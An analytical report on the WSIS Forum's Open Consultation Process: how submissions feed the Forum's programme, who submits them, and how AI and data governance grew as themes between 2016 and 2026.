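# The WSIS Forum's Open Consultation Process: how the Forum's agenda is set

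## What the WSIS Forum is and how its yearly consultation works

The WSIS Forum is a week-long meeting on digital development held in Geneva every year. It is part of the follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a United Nations summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 to agree how the spread of computers, phones and the internet could serve poorer countries as well as rich ones. Four UN bodies organise the Forum: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, which leads the coordination; UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture; the UN Development Programme (UNDP); and UNCTAD, which deals with trade and development. Ministers, regulators, companies, campaign groups, engineers and academics attend, but they do not negotiate a treaty. The week consists of panels, workshops, prizes and an exhibition,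 and it closes with a summary by the chair.

The organisers say the programme is based on proposals that anyone may submit through the Open Consultation Process (OCP), a yearly round of online submissions and open meetings. Testing that claim means following a proposal from the online form to the timetable. The form and the timetable are well documented, but the steps between them are not.

### The summit, the Action Lines and the mandate

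The 2003 summit adopted the Geneva Plan of Action, which sorted the work ahead into eleven Action Lines, numbered C1 to C11. For example, C2 covers infrastructure, C5 covers confidence and security, and C9 covers the media. C7, on practical applications, is divided into eight areas: e-government, e-business, e-learning, e-health, e-employment, e-environment, e-agriculture and e-science. UN agencies act as "facilitators" of the Action Lines. ITU still labels the Forum's sessions by Action Line, although many of them cover subjects that hardly anyone discussed in 2003.

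The Forum began in 2006 as a "cluster" of WSIS-related events, according to a timeline in ITU's *Final Briefing of the Open Consultation Process* (2026). Its present authority comes from the UN General Assembly, which closed a twenty-year review of WSIS on 17 December 2025 by adopting resolution 80/173 by consensus. ITU's *Report on the United Nations General Assembly's overall review of the implementation* (2026) quotes the passages that concern ITU. In them the Assembly reaffirms the Action Lines as the main framework for turning the summit's aims into results, and acknowledges the four organisers' work in establishing the annual Forum. It also calls on the Forum to take account of the outcomes of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a separate UN meeting on internet policy. The Assembly called for the WSIS Forum to continue annually, according to ITU's *First Meeting WSIS Open Consultations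 with Stakeholders* (2026). The next full review is due in 2035.

ITU also acts on instructions from its member states. The main one for WSIS is Resolution 140 of the Plenipotentiary Conference, the meeting of governments that is ITU's highest authority. The version from the 2022 conference in Bucharest applied to the 2026 Forum. A proposal to the 2026 session of the ITU Council was written on the assumption that the next conference, held in Doha in November 2026, would revise the resolution. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, lists the priorities that the 179 participating states agreed on in Doha, from AI standards and submarine cables to radio spectrum for lunar exploration, and mentions neither WSIS nor Resolution 140. But this is a press summary of priorities, so the delegates may have amended the resolution without it being mentioned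 there. The Bucharest version is therefore the last one that can be cited with confidence.

### The 2026 round, step by step

ITU's *Open Consultation Process (OCP)* (2026) says the consultation is meant to help shape the programme, find gaps in the implementation of the Action Lines, and help design a roadmap for later work. Only the first of these purposes concerns the agenda, and the organisers don't promise that the consultation will determine it.

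The round's first public meeting was a one-hour session on 21 January 2026, held at ITU headquarters and online. ITU's deputy secretary-general gave opening remarks, followed by the other organisers, an update on preparations and an open floor. The slides, ITU's *1st Meeting of the Open Consultation Process* (2026), describe the programme as "built through" the consultation. They invite people to propose themes, suggest formats other than the traditional panel and request exhibition space, and urge the audience to beat the previous year's record of 550 submissions.

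The same slides also set out a good deal of the agenda. Under a heading about topics to consider after the UN review, the organisers had already listed about a dozen, including connectivity and its financing, AI governance, data governance, cybersecurity, human rights online, refugees and green technology. They had also listed the main parts of the week, including the ministerial roundtable and the rest of the High-Level Track for senior officials. So submitters in 2026 were working within an existing outline, though a loose one. A topic such as "Gender, Youth and Inclusive Digital Societies" would exclude very few proposals, and the organisers presented the list as a consequence of the review that governments had just finished.

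Respondents then fill in a form. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, human rights organisations, academics and investors, put its completed copy online, and this *WSIS Open Consultation Process Submission* shows what ITU wanted to know. The first part is an opinion survey of about a dozen questions. ITU asked which themes should feature prominently given the outcome of the UN review, what changes of format would make the Forum more effective, and which topics are emerging or underrepresented. It also asked what belongs in the high-level segment and how to make that segment livelier. Other questions covered regional participation, preparatory events, and two AI meetings due in Geneva in the same week, the AI for Good summit and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Respondents could also list new trends under each Action Line, with eighteen headings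 in total because C7 is split up.

The second part is a session request, in which a would-be organiser gives a title, the names of the organising bodies, and a short description with the format, speakers and their affiliations. They may tick up to two "special tracks" from a list of fourteen, such as cybersecurity, digital health, older persons or youth, or write in another. Each form takes only one session, so a group with three ideas must fill it in three times. The submission totals count every form, whether it contains a detailed workshop plan, a set of opinions with no session attached, or both.

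ITU's *Open Consultation Process* page gives the deadline for official submissions as 23:00 Geneva time on 20 March 2026, but its *Second Meeting WSIS Open Consultations with Stakeholders* (2026) gives 31 March. ITU does not explain the difference. An extension seems more likely than an error, because the second document also gives later deadlines for the WSIS Prizes and the photo contest than the January slides do.

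The second open meeting, on 31 March, lasted ninety minutes. Its agenda was much like January's, with an added opening speaker from the Swiss government, the Forum's co-host. Under the original deadline, the submission form had closed eleven days earlier, so people at the meeting could still comment on the plans but could no longer include those comments in a submission.

By May the WSIS secretariat, the ITU staff who receive the submissions and assemble the programme, had reported more than 700 contributions in its slides, *Side event AI4Good Global Summit WSIS Forum 2026* (ITU, 2026). The slides break the contributions down by type of sender, summarise the topics requested and set out a draft agenda for the five days.

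The last step was a briefing on 4 June. ITU's *Final WSIS Forum 2026 Briefing* (2026) describes it as the final meeting of the consultation, but by then its purpose was to inform participants rather than consult them. CADE, a project that follows digital policy on behalf of civil society groups, had announced it as an overview of the programme in *WSIS Forum 2026 opens registration*, and the slides cover venues, badges, confirmed ministers and a day-by-day timetable. Requests for accreditation to attend in person had closed on 15 May. The Forum ran from 6 to 10 July, the first two days at ITU and the rest at the Palexpo exhibition centre.

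### Between the form and the timetable

Some time between late March and early June, somebody turned several hundred submissions into a programme. How they chose is missing from this account, and it is the step that matters most for the organisers' claim.

ITU's 2026 consultation page, its submission page, and the slides for the January and June meetings contain no selection criteria, list of refused proposals, or rule for merging two proposals on the same subject. Such rules may exist inside the secretariat or elsewhere on ITU's website, but a group that read only these documents before filling in the form would not have learned what makes a proposal succeed, who decides, or whether a refusal comes with reasons. GNI seems to have assumed that proposals would be judged in some way, because it asked the organisers to favour sessions with a mix of stakeholders "when evaluating session proposals"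 and to avoid line-ups made up only of ministers.

The organisers' list of special tracks changed between the submission form and the June slides. The form offered fourteen named tracks, while ITU's slides showed twenty-three headings under the title "Special Tracks and Topics". The new headings included data, digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), human rights, internet governance and digital inclusion. Indigenous peoples and sports were no longer headings, though sessions on them may still have been planned.

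The new tracks could have come from the submissions, from the organisers' own list, or from the UN resolution behind that list. If hundreds of people write in about human rights, a human rights track is a sensible response. But data governance, digital public infrastructure, human rights and inclusion were all on the organisers' list in January, before the open meetings had begun. Without some record of how the secretariat got from the submissions to the headings, we can't tell these explanations apart, and quite possibly all of them are partly true.

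### One proposal followed through

GNI's submission is useful because its origin and outcome are both public. GNI based it on a project on the UN review that it had led with Global Partners Digital, a London organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, together with ten civil society partners in eight countries. The opinion part names five broad themes: global governance, connectivity, human rights, data and AI, and a combined theme of equality, labour and the environment. It proposes smaller working sessions in place of large panels, free time in the schedule for urgent subjects, help with travel and visas, and regional meetings alongside the one in Geneva. GNI answered "See above" on formats and "TBD" on hosting a regional forum, and left all eighteen Action Line headings blank.

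The session request is much more specific. It proposes a panel discussion titled "From Negotiation to Implementation: Reimagining the IGF in the WSIS+20 Era", organised by GNI and Global Partners Digital. The format is slightly awkward given the advice about large panels. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* recounts that governments in the UN review had argued over whether the IGF should have a separate segment for governments. Some thought it would increase dialogue between states, while others feared it would erode the IGF's mixed character. They settled on a compromise. GNI wanted the panel to discuss how to make that compromise work in practice, as well as the IGF's activity between annual meetings, its links to national and regional IGFs, and its funding.

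ITU's *From Negotiation to Implementation* (2026) is the matching entry in the Forum's programme, with an identical title and the same two organisers. It is session 279, on Monday 6 July from 10:00 to 10:45, in Room E of ITU's Varembé building and online. ITU lists it as an "Interactive Session", but it lists its own consultation meetings that way too, so we can infer little about the format from the label.

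This is decent evidence that submitting the form can get a session into the programme. Two non-governmental organisations asked for a session on a subject they chose, and a session with their title and names took place. Nothing in the match suggests that the secretariat rewrote their idea or merged it with someone else's.

It does not prove that the submission produced the session. The published copy of the form has no date, and the programme entry contains nothing about how the session was chosen. GNI is a well-connected organisation that had worked on the UN review for months, and it may have discussed the panel with the secretariat separately. The subject also suited the organisers, whose January list included cooperation between the WSIS Forum and the IGF. Perhaps they accepted nearly every proposal, in which case the form is more like a booking system than a competition. Finding out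 what the form itself contributes would require a batch of requests that includes refused ones, and this is a single successful request from a group that chose to publish its form.

The influence of the opinion part is even harder to trace. Human rights and internet governance were among the June headings, as GNI would have wished, but GNI's submission was one of more than 700. Nothing in the June timetable appears to match its idea of concurrent regional meetings. Anyone can check whether a requested session took place, but the programme may not show whether the secretariat took advice on themes and formats.

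### What has changed since 2017

ITU has run the consultation in roughly this form for years, but its schedule has changed considerably. The table compares the 2026 round with three earlier ones. The meeting counts include online launches and final briefings.

| Forum | Opening of the consultation | Form deadline | Meetings | Meeting at the IGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 September 2016 | 1 March 2017 | 4 | None |
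| 2020 | 4 June 2019 | 3 February 2020 | 6 | Berlin, November 2019 |
| 2023 | 7 September 2022 | 1 February 2023 | 4 | Addis Ababa, November 2022 |
| 2026 | 21 January 2026 (first meeting) | 20 March 2026 | 3 | None |

The window for submissions has shrunk. People had six months in the 2017 round, eight in the 2020 round and nearly five in the 2023 round, but only about two in 2026, counting from the first meeting. The form may have gone online earlier, but the General Assembly only settled the Forum's future in mid-December, which is probably why the round began so late. The 2024 and 2025 rounds had started in the autumn. ITU's *Open Consultation Process (OCP)* page for 2024 lists a first meeting in October 2023, and ITU's *First Meeting of the Open Consultation Process* (2024) dates the next year's to 18 November. The secretariat still counted more than 700 submissions for 2026, compared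 with more than 250 for 2017. The short window may have affected who responded, though, because an organisation that fills in the form every year can manage in two months more easily than one that has only just heard of it.

The time between the submission deadline and the Forum has also varied. The secretariat had less than six weeks to turn submissions into a programme for 2023. For 2026 it had fifteen weeks, enough to read several hundred forms and reply to the people who sent them.

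Holding a consultation meeting at the IGF took the process outside Geneva and made it accessible to people who were already travelling to discuss internet policy. The 2024 round also did this, in Kyoto. The 2026 round could hardly have done so, because the 2025 IGF met in June, before the previous WSIS Forum. All three of the 2026 round's meetings took place at ITU headquarters, with online access. The previous year's round had at least four meetings, the fourth in April 2025 (ITU, *Fourth Meeting of the Open Consultation Process*, 2025).

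The organisers have also changed how they describe the consultation's role. ITU's *Open Consultation Process* page for 2017 calls the Forum the only event of its kind with a "completely crowdsourced" programme. ITU's *Shaping the Themes and Format of WSIS Forum 2020* repeats the claim and extends it to the agenda. ITU's *Open Consultation Process* page for 2023 says the programme "will be built on the basis of" the submissions. For 2026, the consultation is described as helping to shape the programme, although the January slides kept the stronger phrase "built through". The later wording is more modest and better fits a process in which the organisers start with a list of topics and a set of fixed events.

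The 2026 call no longer uses the term "binding requests", which appeared in earlier rounds. In 2017 the secretariat counted "binding requests" for partnerships, workshops and exhibition space among the submissions, and in 2023 the deadline applied to official contributions and "binding requests for workshops". ITU does not define the term on either page, but it most likely meant that the people making a request were committing themselves to run the workshop. Nothing on those pages suggests that the Forum's organisers had to accept the request. The session request on the 2026 form serves the same practical purpose by requiring a title, named organisers and speakers.

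The next Forum will run from 21 to 25 June 2027, according to *WSIS Forum 2026* (2026), ITU's home page for the latest edition. The page gives no dates for the consultation before the 2027 Forum. If ITU kept the same intervals as in 2026, the first meeting would fall in early January and the form would close in early March.

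## Who submits proposals, and what the figures show

ITU has published the total number of submissions to the consultation in most years since 2015, often with charts of who sent them and from where. These figures show that the consultation has grown a great deal and that no single group dominates it, but they are much less useful for judging a proposal's chance of success.

### How many submissions

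The totals range from more than 120 for the 2015 Forum, reported in ITU's *Outcomes of the Open Consultation Process* for that year, to more than 700, reported in slides ITU prepared in May 2026. Each number in the table is a minimum, because ITU always writes "more than" or adds a plus sign.

| Forum | Published total | What ITU counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 120 | Proposals for thematic workshops, including requests for partnerships and exhibition space |
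| 2016 | 125 | Proposals on themes and format, including requests for workshops, partnerships and exhibition space |
| 2017 | 250 | As in 2016 |
| 2018 | 250 | As in 2016 |
| 2019 | 300 | As in 2016 |
| 2021 | 500 | As in 2016 |
| 2025 | 200 | Proposals on themes and format, including requests for sessions, partnerships and exhibition space |
| 2026 | 700 | "Contributions and inputs" |

The table has gaps for 2020 and for 2022 to 2024. ITU's consultation pages for 2020, 2022 and 2023 give no totals, though other documents may.

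ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Outcome Document* (2025) reports more than 200 submissions for 2025, which looks wrong beside the record of 550 in the January 2026 slides. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but few people would describe 550 as "more than 200". The secretariat may have reused a sentence from an older document, or counted forms in one place and individual requests in the other. If 550 is right, submissions grew by about a quarter between 2025 and 2026; if the total was close to 200, they more than tripled. The smaller increase seems likelier, because ITU's *World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum 2021* (2021) had already reported more than 500. The 2021 Forum took place entirely online, which probably raised the number because organisations could run a workshop without paying for a trip to Geneva.

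The earlier years have smaller inconsistencies. For 2016, ITU's *Outcomes of the Open Consultation Process* page reports more than 115 submissions, while ITU's *WSIS Forum 2016* (2016), a report on that year's consultation, reports more than 125. The secretariat may have updated only one of them. ITU's *WSIS Forum 2018* (2018), the equivalent report for 2018, attributes its list of suggested themes to the 2017 consultation. If that text was left over from the previous year, the 2018 submission total, which is identical to the 2017 total, might have been left over too.

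The figures also lack a precise unit. "Contributions and inputs" could cover remarks made at the open meetings as well as forms, and although each form is one submission, the forms vary widely. In ITU's 2018 report, the first entry, from a health and environment group in Cameroon, is a few short phrases about literacy, computer education in villages and advertising on the radio. The fourth, from someone formerly at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, fills several pages with an essay on digital trust and a plan for a panel with named speakers.

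### Who sends them

ITU sorts submitters into five groups, sometimes with a sixth for "other". The table shows each group's share for 2016, 2018, 2023 and 2026, with the 2023 shares taken from ITU's slides on that year's consultation. The last column applies the 2026 shares to a total of 700.

| Group | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 | Approximate number, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 24% | 22% | 23% | 29% | 200 |
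| Civil society | 30% | 22% | 20% | 26% | 180 |
| International organisations | 23% | 20% | 21% | 19% | 130 |
| Private sector | 12% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 100 |
| Academia and technical community | 11% | 17% | 17% | 10% | 70 |
| Other | – | – | 4% | 1% | 7 |

The 2026 slides show each percentage next to its group. The charts for the other years list the groups and percentages separately, so the table pairs them on the assumption that both are in the same order. The 2026 shares add up to 99% because of rounding.

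Governments were the largest group in 2026, with their highest share in any of these four years. Together with international organisations, they sent 48% of the submissions, up from 42% in 2018. The other 52% came mostly from civil society, companies and academics. Academia's share fell from 17% to 10% between 2018 and 2026, but the number of academic submissions probably rose, from roughly 40 to 70. ITU's *WSIS Forum 2019* (2019) reported growing private sector interest, thanks to startups, but by 2026 the private sector's share was below its 2018 level.

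The "International organisations" category needs the most careful reading because it includes the organisers. The first entry in the annex to ITU's 2016 report is from ITU itself, which proposed a two-hour workshop on spam with the Internet Society and two anti-spam groups. UN agencies can also influence the programme without filling in the online form. ITU notes in its 2018 report that the chart covers only the form and suggestions from people who had organised workshops at the 2017 Forum, while more than 32 UN agencies are involved in the agenda and workshops. It attached similar notes to the 2019, 2021 and 2023 figures. By 2026 ITU counted more than 50 UN partners in the wider WSIS process. The charts therefore understate the UN's part in the programme, by an amount that can't be calculated from them.

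The charts also count submissions rather than organisations, and they don't separate newcomers from regulars, so they would look much the same whether the process drew in new people or the same few hundred organisations returned every year. For example, the Global Network Initiative and Global Partners Digital, whose 2026 proposal became a session, also ran one together in 2025, according to ITU's session list.

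### Where they come from

| Region | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13% | 25% | 22% |
| The Americas | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Asia and Australasia | 33% | 23% | 28% |
| Eastern Europe and Northern Asia | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Western Europe | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| International | 18% | – | – |

Africa's share of submissions nearly doubled between 2016 and 2018, which is the clearest change. Total submissions also doubled, so Africa's number would have risen from about 16 to about 60. Asia's share fell by ten points, but its number of submissions probably rose from about 40 to nearly 60. These regional shares depend on the same assumption about the order of labels for 2016 and 2018.

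Western Europe's growth is harder to interpret because ITU later dropped the separate "international" category it used in 2016, and many of the organisations in it presumably have their headquarters in Geneva, Paris or another Western European city. An African network or a UN agency with its headquarters in Geneva would count as Western European. ITU noted in 2019, 2021 and 2025 that about half of the Western European submissions came from the headquarters of organisations with an international presence. If the same was true in 2023, such headquarters sent about one in six of all submissions that year.

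### Why there is no acceptance rate

In June 2026 ITU announced that it expected more than 550 sessions. That is nearly four-fifths of the 700 inputs, but it does not necessarily mean that nearly four in five proposals succeeded.

Dividing sessions by submissions doesn't give a reliable success rate, as the 2025 figures show. ITU's outcome document gives the number of sessions as "around 200" in one place and "nearly 250" in another. The success rate would be between 100% and 125% with 200 submissions, and between 36% and 45% with the 550 submissions reported in the January slides.

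The number of inputs is hard to compare with the number of sessions. Many people who submit inputs don't ask for a session, but only give opinions or request a stand in the exhibition. Many sessions also don't begin as inputs. The higher session count for 2025 includes prize ceremonies, exhibitions, social events and roundtables for ministers and regulators, some of which would take place whatever anyone submitted. The secretariat may also combine two proposals into one session. The 550 is itself uncertain, because it was a forecast, and a month earlier, in May, ITU had expected more than 350 "thematic discussions". That may be a narrower category, but neither set of slides defines its term.

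ITU's slides for the May and June 2026 meetings do not allow a real acceptance rate to be calculated, because they give neither the number of forms that requested a session nor the number of those requests that reached the programme.

The 2025 programme suggests that the organisers are fairly lenient about which sessions they accept. ITU's list includes a session on fair communication by the Universal Esperanto Association, and one by a division of Bangladesh's finance ministry whose title includes "the betterment of humanity in life and the afterlife". A strict selection committee would probably have asked for the second title to be changed. But the list leaves out any proposals that the organisers rejected.

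### What submitters wanted changed

Many submitters used the form to advise on how to run the Forum. According to ITU's summary for 2016, they wanted more discussion and fewer prepared speeches, above all in the high-level part, which one submitter called "very stiff". They also wanted fewer workshops, no simultaneous workshops on the same topic, and more women and non-government speakers in the high-level part. Israel's mission to the UN in Geneva suggested radio or television presenters as moderators. CESIR, a French civil society group, wanted the organisers to cut all self-promoting presentations, including those by ministers and senior UN officials, and to give questions from the floor as much time as the speakers.

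The requests in ITU's 2018 report are similar: smaller groups, longer workshops, more audience questions and better gender balance. One proposal was for women and other under-represented groups to lead half the workshops and ask half the questions.

Some of this advice is contradictory. In 2018 submitters asked the organisers to limit simultaneous events as much as possible, but also to include every request. Another suggestion that year was to hold workshops at the same time as the high-level track, which someone had complained about in 2016. ITU doesn't say how many people made each suggestion, so we can't tell which ones were widely shared. A repeated suggestion isn't necessarily a common one either. One about lightning talks appears in almost the same words in both reports, perhaps because one organisation sent it twice or because the secretariat reused its own summary.

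The organisers have followed the advice on dialogue at least as far as changing the formats. The 2025 programme included interactive sessions, knowledge cafés and high-level dialogues. But similar requests continued. In 2021 ITU recorded a suggestion to discourage pre-written remarks, and its *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Open Consultation Process Outcomes* lists roundtables, live polls and a "digital townhall" among the ideas submitted. In 2026 the Global Network Initiative also advised against large panels. Its own 45-minute slot was well short of the two hours ITU had wanted for its spam workshop ten years earlier.

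The organisers have not reduced the number of sessions. If 550 sessions of 45 minutes each were spread over five eight-hour days, about ten would be running at any moment. The draft agenda in ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 4th Meeting Multistakeholder Open Consultation Process* (2025) also runs the high-level and forum tracks at the same time, as does ITU's agenda for 2026. The overlap is partly a result of openness, since a Forum that accepts more proposals without adding days must hold more sessions at once. The secretariat could still schedule sessions on the same subject at different times, but only a check of the full timetable would show whether it does.

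The evidence on gender balance is better but incomplete. ITU reports that participation in 2025 was 44% women and 51% men, without explaining the remaining 5%. These figures cover participants in general, whereas submitters had asked about speakers and workshop leaders. For the 2026 high-level talks, ITU named eleven facilitators from outside government to draw out the trends and challenges that speakers raised. Six are listed as "Ms.", so the group is balanced, but it is small and doesn't include the speakers.

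### Whether anyone can read the submissions

The 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2021 reports reproduce the submissions in annexes, with each sender's name, type and country. In ITU's 2018 report the annexes start on page 16 and continue past page 580, and those for 2019 and 2021 also run to hundreds of pages. The annexes don't record what the secretariat decided about each request, but a patient reader could estimate an acceptance rate for those years by comparing the workshops people asked for with the programme that followed.

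ITU reported the 2025 outcomes in eleven slides, which summarise the suggestions but don't reproduce any submissions. The slides for the May and June 2026 meetings don't reproduce any either. Unless ITU has published later submissions separately, the most recent published ones are in the 2021 annexes.

Submitters can publish their own forms, as the Global Network Initiative did. Derechos Digitales' *Contribution to the open Consultation about the WSIS Forum 2026 event programme* (2026) summarises what that Latin American digital rights group sent in. Organisations that do this are likely to be experienced campaigners with a website and a communications budget, so their forms are a poor guide to the other 700 or so.

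## How artificial intelligence and data governance entered the programme

The themes ITU listed in its summary of the 2016 consultation did not include artificial intelligence (AI). Ten years later, nearly a third of the Forum's session titles mentioned it. AI entered the programme both because submitters asked for it and because the organisers brought it in. Data governance, the question of who may collect, share and profit from data, entered earlier and grew more slowly.

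### AI arrives, 2016 to 2019

ITU's 2016 list includes the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network), "Clouds and drones", digital identity and the future of work. It does not include AI, though somebody may have suggested it. The list already covered data, mainly how to protect it. Submitters suggested "Data and privacy protection" and privacy on social media, as well as better statistics on the summit's goals.

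AI was on the Forum's programme by 2017, and ITU probably put it there. ITU held its first AI for Good summit, a conference on using AI for development, in Geneva from 7 to 9 June that year. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) lists Stephen Ibaraki, an investor and futurist, as moderator of the opening. The following week, Ibaraki chaired a two-hour session at the WSIS Forum called "Artificial Intelligence for good". A report on the session by Digital Watch, a Geneva-based observatory of digital policy, gives his affiliation as ITU (*Artificial Intelligence for good*, 2017). The 2018 Forum had a 45-minute workshop named after the summit, according to ITU's *AI For Good Global Summit* (2018).

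The consultation for 2018 opened in September 2017, three months after Ibaraki's session. In its summary, ITU recorded a recommendation to include AI, blockchain, autonomous vehicles and drones in a track on technology for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). Submitters also proposed AI topics under three Action Lines: the digital economy (C6), near-term uses of AI for development (C7), and the effects of AI and big data on journalism and free expression (C9). Their data topics had also broadened to include open data and the ethics of using big data in humanitarian work.

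The same document has a separate list that ITU attributes to the previous year's consultation, and it includes big data but not AI. If that attribution is right, AI became a common request only after ITU had put it on the programme. But submitters may have got the idea from the news rather than from ITU.

By the 2019 round, ITU reported that "a large share of stakeholders" had raised AI, but it still listed AI as one of several new technologies, along with the Internet of Things, blockchain, 5G and drones.

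### Generative AI in 2023

AI remained a small part of the programme in March 2023. ITU's *Agenda and Programme* (2023) has 148 entries for the week in Geneva, including lunches and yoga classes, and ten have AI in the title. The accountancy firm EY ran a session on governing general-purpose AI, building on a panel it had held at the 2022 Forum. The company World XR asked whether AI would destroy jobs.

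UN bodies ran four of the ten sessions. UNESCO held one on its recommendation on AI ethics, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs held one on assessing e-government, and ITU presented AI for Good. The fourth was an invitation-only meeting of more than 40 UN agencies, described in ITU's *Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* (2023). ITU still described the programme, which included this meeting, as "completely crowdsourced".

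Only one session title mentioned generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or video. IP3, the professional standards arm of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a federation of computing societies, organised the session on 16 March, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ITU's *Generative AI and the Information Society* (2023) lists a live demonstration of ChatGPT and questions about education, jobs and the use of copyrighted material to train AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, had already brought up generative AI in a high-level session two days earlier, according to captions published by ITU (2023).

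The form for that year's Forum had closed on 1 February, so the consultation could apparently add a new subject within about two months. However, the agenda also labels the session "Supporting Partner", so IFIP may have got its place on the programme outside the consultation.

Session organisers can also influence the next year's themes by making suggestions on the summary form ITU gives them. IFIP IP3's *Generative AI and the Information Society* (2023) proposed generative AI as a theme for 2024, saying it had been "on everyone's mind". ITU, which helps organise the Forum, also held a session that year, and its summary, ITU's *AI for Good* (2023), made much the same suggestion.

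### What submitters asked for

The Indian non-profit IT for Change raised the issue of data in two successive consultation rounds. For the 2024 Forum, it asked the organisers to address the "digital and data divide" and argued that democratic control of digital technology was vital to fair development. Its input to the next round, *Open Forum #33 Open Consultation Process Meeting for WSIS Forum 2025* (2025), said that gaps in "data capabilities" had joined the older gaps in connectivity. On this view, a country could get everyone online and still fall behind because it lacked the means to use data.

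In 2026 IT for Change ran a session called "Putting data justice at the heart of AI governance". The subject was close to what it had been requesting in earlier submissions, which suggests that a persistent submitter can get a subject onto the programme. It doesn't show that those submissions changed anyone else's sessions or the organisers' choice of themes.

In 2026, Derechos Digitales asked for a human rights and gender perspective on AI governance, and also raised companies' accountability and new forms of digital work. Several sessions in the programme fit the first request, including one by the Gender in Digital Coalition on indicators for gender equality in AI governance and one by Data Privacy Brasil on connecting AI governance with human rights. At the coalition's session, Pavitra Ramanujam of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international civil society network,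 argued that gender should be part of all digital governance and not "a standalone issue", according to APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026).

Derechos Digitales therefore got much of what it wanted, but other groups supplied the sessions, and they presumably made their own requests.

### What the organisers brought in

The organisers' most visible decision was to hold the Forum alongside AI for Good. ITU's Gitanjali Sah announced this in October 2023, at the first consultation meeting for the 2024 Forum, and said the organisers were trying to arrange adjacent venues. ITU had therefore made the decision before it could have read that round's submissions. This account of the meeting comes from Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event* (2023), a machine-generated report whose details may be unreliable, but the two events did run together the following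 May. According to the same report, an audience member complained that earlier UN resolutions had not dealt adequately with AI, so interest in the subject did not come only from ITU.

The 2024 week also included the UN's first AI Governance Day. In the Swiss Confederation's *Chair's Summary* (2024), the Forum's chair called AI governance discussions "omnipresent in all WSIS processes", but warned that too many separate processes could shut out small and developing countries without the staff to follow them. None of the eleven Action Lines is about data, but the summit's texts do call for the protection of data and privacy, so the chair overstated the gap in writing that data was "not mentioned at all in 2003 and 2005". IISD (2024), a sustainable development institute, reported broad agreement that the WSIS Forum, AI for Good and the IGF should together advance the summit's vision.

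ITU has kept the two events in the same week since then, but they remain separate. In 2026, according to ITU, national delegates, UN staff, people under 18 and up to two representatives of each non-governmental organisation on the official UN list could enter AI for Good free with a Forum badge. ITU did not list company employees or academics among those eligible.

The organisers also influence the programme through the special tracks, which in 2026 included "Emerging Technologies, AI, and Innovation" and "Data". The secretariat almost certainly makes the final decision on these tracks, because ITU writes the options on the submission form and publishes the final list, but ITU has not explained who approves the list.

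ITU also promoted generative AI through the 2026 iSAFE ("Inclusive & Secure AI For Everyone") hackathon. The five challenges in ITU's May slides included detecting synthetic media, building safeguards for trustworthy AI and improving a "CyberPeace Chatbot". The chatbot's name suggests the involvement of an outside partner, which may have proposed the competition. Whoever proposed it, a contest with set challenges guarantees AI a place in the week, including an award ceremony on the Thursday.

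### The UN's AI dialogue in the same week

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the Forum's first two days. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting for governments and other groups to discuss the civilian use of AI. The 2026 meeting drew more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026).

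The 2026 Dialogue was linked to the WSIS Forum mostly by timing. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments attached the Dialogue to AI for Good and didn't mention the WSIS Forum. All three meetings fell in the same week because ITU was already holding AI for Good and the WSIS Forum together. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an event notice from a partnership on digital trade, describes the Dialogue as "in the margins" of AI for Good but only "during the same week" as the WSIS meetings.

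The Dialogue also had its own agenda and ran a separate consultation. Its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, were responsible for choosing its main topics. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website has a page for all the written submissions, which ITU does not seem to have offered for the WSIS Forum in recent years. The WSIS form asked for views on the Dialogue, but anyone who wanted to influence the Dialogue's themes also had to make a submission to the Dialogue's own consultation.

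The Forum and the Dialogue had some participants and subjects in common. APC took part in the Forum and gave a keynote address at the Dialogue. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, Egypt's communications ministry and the five UN regional commissions held a Forum session on regional approaches to both processes.

Of the 78 Forum sessions with AI in the title, 47 were on the Monday and Tuesday, when the Dialogue was also meeting. People who cared most about AI governance had to choose between the two events or send colleagues to one. The clash should not recur in 2027, because the United Nations plans to hold the second Dialogue in New York in May, a month before the next Forum.

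### How much of the programme is about AI

The table compares titles in ITU's agendas for the 2023 and 2026 Forums. It counts every entry, including ceremonies and closed meetings.

| | March 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda entries | 148 | 241 |
| Titles mentioning AI | 10 (7%) | 78 (32%) |
| AI titles with a UN body among the organisers | 4 | About 17 |
| Titles mentioning generative AI | 1 | 4 |
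| Titles mentioning data | 3 (2%) | 17 (7%) |

ITU's 2026 agenda lists fewer than half of the 550 sessions the agency had forecast a month earlier. ITU may have used a broader count in its forecast, in which case AI's share of the whole week could differ from its share of the agenda.

AI was easily the most common specific subject in the 2026 session titles, while only about 20 titles mentioned women, girls or gender. But two-thirds of the titles did not mention AI, and about a dozen mentioned it only as a backdrop, with phrases such as "in the age of AI". Fashion probably explains some of the increase, since a group with a session on education or mentoring can easily add AI to the title. A count of titles also misses sessions that discussed AI under another name, such as one on automated driving.

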